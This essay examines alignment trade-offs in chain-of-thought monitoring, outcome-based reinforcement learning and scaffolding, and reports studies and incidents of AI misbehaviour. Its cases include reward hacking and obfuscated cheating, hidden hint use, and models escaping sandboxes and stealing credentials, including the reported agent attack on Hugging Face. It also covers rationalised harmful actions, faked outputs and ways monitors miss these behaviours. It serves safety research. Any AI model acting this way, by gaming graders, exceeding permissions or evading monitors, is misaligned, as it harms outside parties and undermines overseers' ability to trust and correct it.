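They also suggest work that could reduce or avoid the trade-off. Robustness research tries to keep a system's behaviour stable under unfamiliar or hostile inputs, which could block many attempts at misuse without giving anyone a new way to redirect the system. However, a very robust system with bad goals would be hard to correct. AI control, which aims to prevent harm even from a system that is trying to cause it, could also help, especially if developers combine it with information about who is using their systems and how. Independent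 risk assessments, liability, checks on customers' identities and anything that makes the race between developers less intense could reduce both takeover and misuse.

Monitoring a model's chain of thought has much in common with control. A monitor can flag a plan to cause harm whether the idea came from the model or the user, and monitoring doesn't make the model more obedient. But the developer decides what the monitor looks for, so monitoring offers little protection if the developer misuses the system.

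## Chain of thought: a capability gain that made reasoning readable

Chain of thought has the strongest claim of any technique to helping both capability and alignment. That claim assumes that models must write in order to reason at length, and that someone reading the text can tell when a model misbehaves. The evidence for the first assumption is stronger.

### Why long reasoning has to be written

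A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can take before it produces a word. Each layer can do many calculations in parallel, but a calculation that needs the result of another has to happen in a later layer. A longer series of steps has to go through the written text, which Korbak and colleagues compare to working memory.

*CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks* (Dhoot and Hao, 2026) uses a puzzle to show the difficulty. The puzzle starts with 3 and repeats the same calculation for three rounds: multiply by 83, add 15, and keep the remainder after dividing by 97. The results are 70, 5 and 42, and each depends on the one before. A model that writes down each result has to manage only one round at a time, so eight rounds would need more text but no more layers.

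Theorists have proved versions of this. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and limited numerical precision can solve only a narrow class of problems if it has to answer at once. This class, called AC⁰, contains problems that circuits of logic gates can solve in a fixed number of stages however long the input is. If the transformer can write T intermediate steps first, it can solve any problem that a circuit of T gates can. In experiments, writing intermediate steps greatly improved accuracy on tasks such as repeated squaring, especially for models with few layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reviews related results, including a proof that a transformer that can write without limit can carry out any computation a computer can. In such proofs, the transformer usually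 writes out the state of a simulated machine after every step.

These theorems describe what some transformer could do, and a trained model may do much less. Real models show the same weakness. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites tests of Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, on problems built from chains of simple text operations. Each extra operation cut its success rate by a factor of two to three. Even at a factor of two, five more operations would reduce a 90% success rate to less than 3%.

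Models learn from human text, so the reasoning steps that help them most tend to be in human language, which people can read. Korbak and colleagues call this the externalised reasoning property, meaning that on sufficiently difficult tasks a transformer has to write out some of its reasoning, and by default people can understand it.

### Reasoning that is needed and reasoning that is a habit

Models also write out reasoning that they could have done silently. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this propensity to think out loud from the necessity of doing so. A monitor can rely much more on necessity, because a model that cannot do a task silently has to write out its reasoning or fail. A model that writes only out of habit might stop if it is trained differently or detects that somebody is reading.

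Necessity helps only if dangerous actions need that much reasoning. Korbak and colleagues think many of the worst ones probably do, such as sabotage or a model secretly copying itself to another computer, because these require planning and avoiding detection. They do not expect every dangerous action to need it, particularly once people routinely trust AI systems with important tasks. They also say it is unclear how much of monitoring's success so far came from necessity and how much from habit.

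### Catching a model that cheats

The best-known success comes from OpenAI. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (March 2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues described the training of what was then the company's most advanced model. The model earned rewards by passing automatic tests on programming tasks, and it found two shortcuts that let it pass without doing the work. Both left recognisable traces in the code, so the team could later find every use of them with a text search and check how many each of two monitors had caught.

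Both monitors were GPT-4o, a weaker model than the one they monitored, and had the same instructions. One was given only the monitored model's actions, and the other was also given its reasoning.

| What the monitor saw | First shortcut caught | Second shortcut caught | Both together | Share of alarms that matched the text search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions only | 40% | 80% | 60% | 81% |
| Actions and reasoning | 93% | 97% | 95% | 77% |

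Access to the reasoning cut the share of missed cheating from 40% to 5%. The slightly lower figure in the last column doesn't necessarily mean more false alarms, because the monitors were looking for any misbehaviour and the text search recognised only these two kinds. For the same reason, the 95% applies only to these two shortcuts, which were widespread and fairly simple. The researchers found few cheats that the monitor missed, but they had not looked systematically.

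Baker and colleagues also tested whether a developer could use the monitor to train the cheating away. They used a less advanced model, tasks that made cheating easy, and a separate way of detecting it. Without any penalty, the model cheated more and more during training, but its plans to cheat were so explicit in its reasoning that a monitor reading only the reasoning caught nearly every case. The team then trained another copy, rewarding it only when it passed the tests without triggering the monitor.

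The penalised model solved more tasks honestly and cheated less. However, it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of it because the penalty had removed most of the evidence.

A developer without a separate measure of cheating would have seen only improvement, with more tests passed and hardly any alarms. Early in training the improvement was real, as the penalised model did more honest work than the other and cheated no more often. In a further comparison, the team used the monitor to screen each model's attempts and accepted the first that passed. Cheating among the penalised model's accepted attempts began to rise quickly about a quarter of the way through training. A developer who could recognise that point could stop there and keep the benefit. Baker and colleagues doubt that developers can recognise it on harder and more varied tasks, so they suggest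 not applying such penalties to the chain of thought.

The monitor in the penalty experiment read only the model's reasoning. A monitor that also saw the model's actions would probably have caught some of the cheating, but it would have had to rely on the actions, and monitoring actions alone had missed 40% of the cheating in the first experiment.

### Whether models mention the hints they use

Research on whether a model's written reasoning leaves out things that influenced its answer has been less encouraging. Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, the safety report published with that model in 2025, describes one such study. Researchers gave the model multiple-choice questions along with a clue to the answer, such as a professor's opinion or what looked like leaked grading code. When the clue changed the model's answer, its reasoning often did not mention the clue.

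METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeated the test and got the same result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, within the margin of error. But in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR argues that the clues were too easy to show much about monitoring. The model could understand them without writing anything, so it had no need to mention them.

METR therefore wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty, some requiring the model to do arithmetic or solve a riddle. It paired them with mathematics questions that the model had failed ten times out of ten, so that a correct answer almost certainly came from the clue. METR classed a clue as requiring chain of thought if the model had at most a 1% chance of decoding it without writing out its reasoning, and kept only clues that the model could decode at least 95% of the time when it did write. In 21,272 runs with such clues,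 METR found only three in which a model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue.

This standard is looser than Anthropic's. METR would accept a chain of thought in which the model falsely claims to have seen a sum in a dream and then works it out, because every important step is there. A monitor can still use those steps to check for cheating, despite the false claim.

METR also gave another model, OpenAI's o3, the question and the reasoning but not the clue, and asked it to guess whether there had been one. It identified 99.3% of the runs with clues and wrongly flagged 3.8% of the honest runs. It did almost as well on the easiest clues, which models often failed to mention. One likely reason is that the model could not solve these questions without a clue, so a correct answer with no real working behind it would have looked suspicious. Misbehaviour outside the laboratory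 may not leave such an obvious gap. METR also had to use an unnatural prompt, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of the clues more than 85% of the time. This prompt may have made models mention clues more. The results held up when METR made modest attempts to get models to hide their reasoning.

Dhoot and Hao found a similar pattern in 11 models from six families, repeating an experiment that Scott Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind had run only on Gemini models. When given a simple hint towards a wrong answer, models chose that answer without disclosing that they had used the hint more often than they would have chosen it without the hint. The difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points and was largest for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. With hints that took some calculation to decode, the difference was never more than 5 points. This smaller difference is weaker evidence than it seems,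 because models rarely followed the harder hints at all, and the experiment cannot show whether they were unable to use them or less inclined to.

Their work also shows that whether a task forces a model to write out its reasoning depends on the model. Most of the 11 had to write out their reasoning to multiply multi-digit numbers, but GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 did not. In another test, where models were not told to hide anything, those that followed a hint concealed it less than 30% of the time, even when they could have decoded it silently. Dhoot and Hao warn that training against monitors could remove this habit of openness.

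### What an omission means

Researchers disagree about how serious it is when a model fails to mention a hint. Zaman and Srivastava argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests mistake incomplete accounts for false ones, since no short text could describe everything that happens inside a network. In some models, more than half of the chains of thought that failed a hint test passed other tests of faithfulness. Giving models more room to write also made them mention hints much more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison, using only one type of hint, in which reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models not trained to reason.

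*Cot Is Not Explainability* (2025) is more sceptical and objects to treating the text as an explanation at all. It estimates that almost a quarter of recent papers that use chain of thought treat it as one, including 38% of those on medical AI. Both sides can be right, because they want the text for different purposes. A doctor who relies on a diagnosis needs to know everything important that influenced it, while a monitor looking for a plan to cheat needs only one clear sign of it.

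However, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, show that important influences can go unmentioned even when a model has to write in order to reach its answer. In one experiment, models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families diagnosed difficult medical cases. The researchers removed one fact about the patient, such as sex, and measured how much less often the model reached the correct diagnosis. They then calculated

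R = (p_with − p_without) / p_with,

where p_with and p_without are the chances of a correct diagnosis with and without the fact. R is the smallest share of correct diagnoses that the fact must have influenced. If the model is right 50% of the time with the patient's sex and 40% without it (invented figures), sex influenced at least a fifth of the correct diagnoses. A readable chain of thought should then mention its influence at least a fifth of the time. If it does so only 2% of the time, it achieves a tenth of the minimum.

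Bürger and colleagues counted only cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct diagnosis without writing out its reasoning first, so the text could not be a justification for an answer the model had already worked out. The patient's sex still influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses, and another clinical fact influenced at least 24%, but the text almost never mentioned either influence.

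Their explanation is that necessity comes in degrees, and they distinguish four levels:

- At level 0, the model may be able to reach the answer without writing.
- At level 1, it must write to reach the answer, but the influence that the monitor is looking for may enter silently. For instance, the model may write out a conversion of laboratory values and then take the patient's age into account in a single step.
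- At level 2, the influence cannot be separated from the written reasoning, though it may be spread thinly through it as a slight bias.
- At level 3, the model must spend many consecutive steps mainly on the thing that the monitor is looking for.

They found failures at the first three levels and suggest that monitoring will become reliable at level 3, as long as the text stays legible and nobody has trained the model to hide things. This fits METR's results, because decoding a hard clue itself takes several steps.

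The medical cases are harmless, and a fact about a patient may have its proper effect without being discussed. But the result means that a monitor can rely on the written reasoning only when the misbehaviour itself takes a lot of reasoning, as an elaborate plan for sabotage probably would, and not just when the task is hard. A slight bias towards one company's products, or a little less effort on work whose failure would serve the model's goals, might never appear in the text.

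### How readable models have been

By late 2025, two developers had published broader measurements. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) describes 13 evaluations across 24 test environments. Some evaluations change the model's situation and test whether a monitor can tell why the model's behaviour changed. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions and test whether the monitor can identify which one the model used. The rest test whether the monitor can tell if the result has some property, such as involving cheating.

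The main score multiplies the share of cases that the monitor correctly flags by the share it correctly clears. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) calls this score g-mean² and uses it to follow models through training. A monitor that gets both kinds of case right 90% of the time scores 0.81, while one that tosses a coin scores 0.25. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears nothing.

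OpenAI found that most leading reasoning models were fairly easy to monitor, and that reading their reasoning worked much better than watching their actions and outputs in almost every setting. However, monitorability was very low in a test of reasoning about sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Giving the monitor more time to think helped more when it could see the model's reasoning.

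Asking the model a follow-up question, such as whether it had done anything suspicious, also helped monitoring. This worked better when the monitor saw the reasoning behind the model's reply as well as the reply itself, so models revealed less in their answers than in their chains of thought.

Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* uses a language model to score each chain of thought from 0 to 4 on two simpler properties. Legibility is whether a person can follow the text, and coverage is whether it contains all the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. The researchers scored only correct answers to difficult questions, so that reaching the answer took some real reasoning and a confused failure would not count against the text. They first checked the method on chains of thought they had scrambled or cut, and the scores fell as expected.

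Five models from Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba scored 97% to 100% of the maximum for legibility and 95% to 99% for coverage. These scores show how readable the models were by default, when they had no reason to hide anything. They also would not reveal the omissions that Bürger and colleagues found, because a chain of thought that gives a complete argument for a diagnosis can earn full marks for coverage even if the patient's sex also influenced the result.

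### The monitorability tax

Baker and colleagues expected that developers might have to accept weaker models or more expensive answers to keep reasoning readable, and called this sacrifice the monitorability tax. Part of the tax is the benefit a developer gives up by not training the chain of thought directly. The penalty experiment shows that this benefit can be real, since the penalised model was at first both more capable and better behaved.

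Another part comes from the choice of model. A larger network does more computation for each word, so it can do more of its reasoning without writing it down. OpenAI trained a series of models, using roughly a hundred times as much computing power in initial training for the largest as for the smallest. It then gave them all reinforcement learning on the same mathematics, science and coding tasks, and compared how easy they were to monitor at equal capability. In general, a smaller model that reasoned for longer could reach similar capability to a larger model that reasoned briefly, and the smaller model was easier to monitor.

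OpenAI expresses the resulting tax in two ways, which an example with invented numbers can separate.

| Option (all numbers invented) | Computing cost per task | Capability | Monitorability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large model, brief reasoning | 1 | 70 | 0.5 |
| Small model, long reasoning | 3 | 70 | 0.8 |
| Large model, longer reasoning | 3 | 74 | 0.6 |

The small model is as capable as the large model reasoning briefly, but it uses two more units of compute. With those two units, the large model could have reasoned longer and been four points more capable, so the tax is four points. OpenAI describes the actual capability loss as small and the gain in monitorability as considerable.

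This result is less certain than the general trend that longer reasoning makes models easier to monitor. OpenAI trained each model only once, and a medium-sized one did not fit the pattern. The capability tests covered the same subjects as the training, so the loss could be larger on other subjects. The comparison also leaves out waiting time, which matters to customers and is probably longer when a model writes more.

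Letting models write out their reasoning had a negative alignment tax, but keeping that reasoning as informative as possible has a positive one, at least when the alternative is a larger model that writes less. A reader of Dhoot and Hao's post concluded that it would be safer to keep models the same size and let them think for longer, but wondered how much capability longer thinking alone could add. If it cannot add enough, the tax will rise as developers aim for greater capability.

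### How the property could be lost

Korbak and colleagues published their warning in July 2025, when the evidence was mostly encouraging. They described four ways readable reasoning could disappear.

1. Developers could greatly increase outcome-based reinforcement learning, and the text could drift away from ordinary language. In the two large training runs that OpenAI examined, monitorability rose early on and then changed little, but two runs cannot show what would happen at a much larger scale.

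2. Developers could train the chain of thought directly, for example to make it shorter, tidier or less offensive. The penalty experiment is the clearest evidence of this danger.

3. Training could put pressure on the reasoning indirectly. The same network usually writes the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to please people may also change the reasoning. Developers who use a monitor to find and repair faults in their training tasks may also leave behind the forms of cheating that the monitor misses. Baker and colleagues used their monitor in this way and had seen no sign of the effect.

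4. New network designs could let models reason at length without writing. That would remove the necessity on which the strongest case for monitoring depends.

Some measures of readability declined in 2026, and new concern arose about models' ability to control what they write. The safety gain from chain of thought is therefore well supported for the models of 2025, but how much of it will last until systems are dangerous is uncertain. That depends largely on developers, who choose how to train their models and which designs to use.

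Korbak and colleagues want developers to agree on standard tests of monitorability, publish the results when they release a model, and consider those results when making decisions about training and deployment. If monitorability falls during training, for instance, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model.

They make no recommendation about showing the reasoning to users. Anthropic showed users the reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, partly to build trust and help outside researchers, but acknowledged that this might also help people get around the model's safeguards. Korbak and colleagues agree that users could notice and report problems, but worry that a company whose customers read the raw reasoning would want to train the model to make it look respectable. Baker and colleagues suggest showing a summary written by another model instead, although even this could influence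 the reasoning if users' preferences are later used in training.

Korbak and colleagues also don't treat readable reasoning as an absolute priority. Training the reasoning directly might improve alignment substantially, and a firm promise never to do so would rule that out. They say a developer could reasonably accept a small loss of monitorability in return for a dramatic improvement in alignment. Given the penalty experiment, it would be hard to know whether the improvement was real, because the training may have damaged the monitor that would normally confirm it.

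## Reinforcement learning on outcomes: stronger reasoning and more reward hacking

Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards only the result, so developers can use it to avoid training a model's reasoning directly. This method produced the reasoning models whose reasoning people can read, but it also encourages reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in a task or its grader instead of doing the task as intended.

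### How a model learns from results

Training starts with a network that can already predict text and has usually learned to imitate some worked solutions. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes an imitation stage followed by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In a common version, each round of reinforcement learning has four steps.

1. The model writes several separate attempts at a problem, each with its own chain of thought.
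2. A program checks the results, for example by comparing a number with the known answer or by running tests on code. An attempt that passes earns 1 and an attempt that fails earns 0.
3. The training algorithm subtracts the average reward from each attempt's reward. If two of eight attempts pass, the average is 0.25, so a pass counts as +0.75 and a failure as −0.25.
4. The algorithm adjusts the network to make attempts with positive numbers more likely and attempts with negative numbers less likely.

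The algorithm treats each attempt as a whole, without information about which sentences of the reasoning helped, so a pointless detour in a successful attempt also becomes more likely. Over many problems, useful habits such as checking a sum appear more often in successes than in failures, so training strengthens them.

The method raises capability because checking an answer is usually much easier than writing a good solution, and because the model can discover ways of reasoning that nobody demonstrated. But it needs answers that can be checked. Pachocki writes that current algorithms generally improve easily measured skills faster than hard-to-measure ones. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* similarly says that models barely seem to try on conceptual and writing tasks that a program can't grade. Much alignment research consists of such tasks, so the method may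 help capability research more than alignment research.

### The benefits for alignment

Pachocki argues that a reward based only on results gives the model no direct incentive to hide a bad plan in its reasoning. A developer can then monitor the abilities that come from reasoning, though not tendencies that need no written reasoning. OpenAI hid the chain of thought of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users mainly to avoid later pressure to train that text. It also wanted to stop other developers from training their own models on the chain of thought.

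Reinforcement learning can also reward good conduct, as when an AI grader judges a model's actions against written principles. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, whether a system tries to do what people ask, from value alignment, whether it acts on good principles when instructions conflict or the situation is unfamiliar. Training a model to follow written principles can help with both, but the results depend on which situations the training covers, and this matters more for value alignment.

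### Rewarding whatever passes the check

A model can also earn its reward for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites the example of a game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin.

OpenAI found more serious cases in training runs for its 2026 models. One task was to recreate a software library that the agent could test but not read. The agent found a flaw that let it write files into the place that held the original, and it copied the original into its answer. Another task was to publish a post with a particular timestamp on a mock social media site that had no way to set one. The agent gave itself full control of the machine and changed the time. It earned the reward in both cases,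 so the training made similar behaviour more likely.

A simple calculation shows why cheating matters more on hard tasks. Let c be the chance that an attempt is a cheat, k the chance that a cheat passes and h the chance that an honest attempt passes. The share of rewarded attempts that are cheats is

c × k / (c × k + (1 − c) × h).

The table assumes that the model cheats in one attempt out of a hundred. All the numbers are invented.

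| Chance that an honest attempt passes | Share of rewarded attempts that are cheats, if 90% of cheats pass | The same share, if 9% of cheats pass |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 20% | 4% | 0.5% |
| 2% | 31% | 4% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

A better grader helps a lot on hard tasks, but on an impossible task, every rewarded attempt is a cheat the grader missed. Developers can't avoid this problem by keeping to easy tasks, because when every attempt passes, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing. A stronger model therefore needs harder tasks.

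### From cheating to attacks

In *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether cheating on programming exercises, which does little harm in itself, leads to anything worse. They used large-scale reinforcement learning to train a model of the same class as Anthropic's Opus models on 80 tasks from production training that they knew to be hackable. They consider the resulting model, Hacker-Opus, a plausible example of what training might produce if a developer made little effort to prevent reward hacking.

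Hacker-Opus learned to cheat, and in simulated security tests it broke out of its isolated environment, stole login details and attacked outside systems to get an answer key. In one test, it attacked an outside target it had described as real, even though the instructions prohibited attacking any outside target. It also tampered with its own reward and gave advice on building biological weapons when it appeared that a grader would reward it. The version before this training made no unauthorised attacks.

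Hacker-Opus appeared aligned where there was no clear grader and no high score to gain by misbehaving, and the researchers found no sign that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research. This is somewhat reassuring, but it also meant that ordinary alignment tests gave little warning of the misbehaviour. Qi and colleagues tentatively conclude only that reward hacking in training is a plausible risk factor behind the real incidents of 2026. They chose tasks for being hackable, so their experiment doesn't show how small a share of faulty tasks would have the same effect.

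### Hard objectives and biased reasoning

Pachocki describes another way training for results can go wrong. If a model's reasoning seems aligned at first and developers then train it heavily on extremely difficult tasks, it may learn to rationalise, twisting that reasoning to permit whatever gets the task done. He thinks this probably happened in a recent security incident involving another company's model, which he doesn't name.

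An incident that Anthropic investigated fits his description. During a security exercise, Anthropic told its model Claude Mythos 5 that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. The model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model repeatedly wrote in its chain of thought that everything was simulated.

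Anthropic tested this by rerunning the model from points in the record with altered evidence. Stronger signs that the internet was real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Copies of the model that saw the same evidence without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise a real system. The incident also showed that a readable chain of thought can mislead a monitor. The biased reasoning led one of Anthropic's newer monitors to accept that the environment was simulated, so it would have missed the incident.

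The investigation doesn't establish that reinforcement learning caused the bias. Anthropic found biased reasoning in its training runs, but the rate did not rise as training went on, and it could not identify a single root cause. Adding more alignment tasks to the reinforcement learning reduced the bias. Pachocki's mechanism remains plausible, but this evidence counts somewhat against it as an explanation of this case. Anthropic was also investigating its own model, although it has agreed to an independent investigation by METR.

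### Measuring the capability of a model that cheats

Reward hacking also makes it harder to tell how much capability the training has added. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks to estimate its 50% time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that a model completes half the time (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*).

METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a forbidden strategy instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR's estimate for the model depends almost entirely on how METR scores such attempts.

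| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

None of the three is a good measure of honest ability. Counting a cheat as a success credits the model with work it did not do, while counting it as a failure ignores the chance that the model could have done the work honestly. Excluding these attempts removes all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR does not consider any of the numbers robust. It believed the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmarks and the long-term trend.

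The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, which is a serious problem when weighing capability against safety. The fixed-capability comparison needs two systems that can do the same things, and the net-effect test needs an estimate of how much a technique speeds up AI development to measure its downside. A developer that counts cheats as successes could mistake worse behaviour for a gain in capability.

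### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, reward hacking led to an attack on another company. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 security tasks. In each task, an agent must use a specified flaw to break into a piece of software and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in separate environments without internet access. It left out the safeguards that apply to the models its customers use, because it wanted to measure the agents' full ability.

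According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents next turned a service for installing software into a message board, then exploited flaws in that service to reach the internet. They used login details they found exposed online to break into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. An unreleased research model did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

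Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt report that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI presents the search for solutions online as a main motive for the attack, whereas Wijk and colleagues think the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and expected the scorer to reject a flag unless they had used the specified flaw. So they looked for ways to make their cheating appear legitimate, and hoped that Hugging Face held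 records of other test runs that would reveal how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had found the flag, so the agents could have passed with the flags they already had, and the attack didn't improve their scores.

Many of the agents had tasks they could not solve. No OpenAI model had ever produced a correct answer to 198 of the tasks (22% of the total), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to break into through the specified flaw. If so, models may also have passed some impossible tasks in earlier tests by a different route, which OpenAI's scorer would not have detected. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board, so the persistence that helps with difficult problems made this failure worse.

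### What the agents' reasoning revealed

In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". The chains of thought that OpenAI and the outside investigators later published contradict this. One agent described the attack as "arguably unauthorized" and still put the goal first. Another concluded that it should not run code on Hugging Face's systems, but went ahead after treating another agent's "GO" message, which set a six-minute deadline, as authorisation. Some agents refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. Investigators would have had much less basis for judging whether the agents knew they were hacking if they had seen only the agents' actions.

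The records also give some support for not applying rewards to a model's reasoning. At least 20% of the agents Wijk and colleagues studied showed a clear interest in altering the record of their actions, and about 7% succeeded in faking some output, though only in small tests. The agents seemed uninterested in disguising their reasoning, although anyone with the full record could read it. Wijk and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's practice of not training on the chain of thought may explain this, but also think the agents may have assumed that their scorers don't read it.

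The investigators had more than a thousand very long records, too many to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that took part in the attack. They found that it often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent it was studying, so their account may be too charitable to the agents.

OpenAI's monitors were not running on these tests. The company says its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had already used lessons from the incident to improve its monitoring, so this is weaker evidence of how well the system would catch an unfamiliar attack.

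### Changes to training

By late August 2026, OpenAI had announced several changes to its reinforcement learning.

- More graders assess how a model did a task as well as whether it succeeded, and they reward it for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.
- New training tasks teach agents to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents, and to keep to their original permissions during long tasks.
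- A monitor must read the chain of thought in all training and testing that gives tools to models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff receive a severe alert and can't show within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
- Thresholds based on severity determine whether OpenAI stops a run at once, corrects the problem during training or fixes it before the next run.

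In the last row of the earlier table, the task is impossible, so only cheats can pass. The grader can address this by rewarding the model for stopping and correctly reporting that the task is impossible. If a fifth of honest attempts ended this way, the share of rewarded attempts that were cheats would fall from 100% to about 4%, even if 90% of cheats still passed. But this requires a grader that can identify impossible tasks. If it also rewarded the model for giving up on hard but solvable tasks, the model would lose some of the persistence that makes it useful.

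Anthropic has also renewed its efforts to repair or remove tasks that encourage misbehaviour. Qi and colleagues recommend attacking training tasks to find their weaknesses and monitoring what models do during training. Since some cheating will still get through, they also suggest inoculation prompting, which means telling the model during training that exploiting the task is acceptable there. This is meant to make the model less likely to learn that breaking rules is acceptable elsewhere.

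It will be hard to tell whether such changes have worked. METR was partly reassured by how easy GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. If later models misbehave much less, METR might become more worried, since the models could have learned to avoid detection. Telling whether a model had improved or was hiding its misbehaviour would require deep access to a company's systems, which an ordinary test before release doesn't provide. The danger of hidden misbehaviour would be greater if developers used a chain-of-thought monitor to set rewards, as in OpenAI's earlier penalty experiment.

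### Reinforcement learning or faulty tasks

Faulty tasks and graders account for much of the harm. The agent that copied the software library would have received no reward from a grader that checked its method. Hacker-Opus attacked other systems only after training on hackable tasks, but it also had much more reinforcement learning than its starting version, so comparing the two can't separate the effects of the tasks and the extra training. A better comparison would be a copy trained for the same amount on sound tasks.

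Some of the harm does not fit this explanation. OpenAI trains agents to work together through an approved tool, and believes that their unauthorised messaging began as an extension of that training. Later rewards strengthened it. A perfect grader for the original cooperative tasks might not have prevented the habit from starting. Redwood Research is unsure how much misbehaviour would remain if developers perfected the incentives in their current training tasks.

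Developers are also unlikely to get a perfect set of tasks. OpenAI says unstable infrastructure, subtle configuration errors and the scale of training make it hard to ensure that every problem has a legitimate solution. A clever shortcut is sometimes what a user wants, so even a careful grader may not know which shortcuts to penalize. Qi and colleagues expect reward hacking to become harder to remove as models get smarter, because a smarter model can find faults that its developers missed.

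Outcome-based reinforcement learning is therefore safer with better tasks, but using it at scale predictably produces faults. Repairing tasks, monitoring training and sometimes halting it are part of the method's alignment tax. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold when it published its account in August. It describes the engineering work as substantial and the research delays as significant.

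## Scaffolding: whether systems built from readable steps are safer

A developer can also make a model more useful without further training by improving the scaffold around it. In 2023, several people argued that this was an unusually safe way to build powerful AI, because humans would design the steps and could read what passed from one step to the next. The argument depends on developers building agents this way, and they mostly have not.

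### One task, step by step

*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven scaffolds, called harnesses in the paper, on 300 simulated work tasks. In one task, an agent collects documents from participants. One participant has sent a revised CV, which replaces an earlier one, and a declaration that is still valid. The agent must save the right files, record them in a register and remind anyone whose documents are missing. A typical scaffold would handle this in a loop.

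1. The scaffold sends the model the instructions and a list of tools. The model writes a plan, such as going through each participant's messages, saving the latest documents and then updating the register.
2. The model writes a request to use a tool, for example to download an attachment. The scaffold's code downloads the file and adds the result to the text that the model reads next.
3. The model remembers nothing about the task from one request to the next except what the scaffold sends back to it. When this text grows too long, the scaffold drops or summarises the older parts.
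4. Before finishing, the model compares the saved files with the register and corrects any mistakes it finds.

Yao and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna on this task with several scaffolds. With Hermes, the model downloaded only the CV, recorded the declaration as missing and sent the participant an unnecessary reminder. It later found nothing wrong because it checked only the files it had saved. With Goose, the model kept both documents and sent that participant no reminder. Each combination ran only once, so the difference may be partly chance.

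### The case from 2023

Christiano argued that agents are safer than equally capable single models. He meant agents in which each part does a task that people understand and the parts exchange information that people can read. He gave roughly four reasons.

- A person could judge each step. An agent such as AutoGPT, a popular program of 2023, pursued a goal through actions that a person would rate highly as ways of achieving it. Nobody had to turn the goal into a measurable score, so there was no score to cheat.
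- Weaker models would be enough. If good scaffolding supplies some of the ability, developers reach any given level with a smaller model, and Christiano thought a smaller model was much less likely to learn to deceive its trainers.
- The parts communicate in readable text, so it is easier to tell what the whole system is doing and why.
- There are more places to intervene, because people can inspect or change the work between any two steps.

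Christiano even thought that agents might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking appeared.

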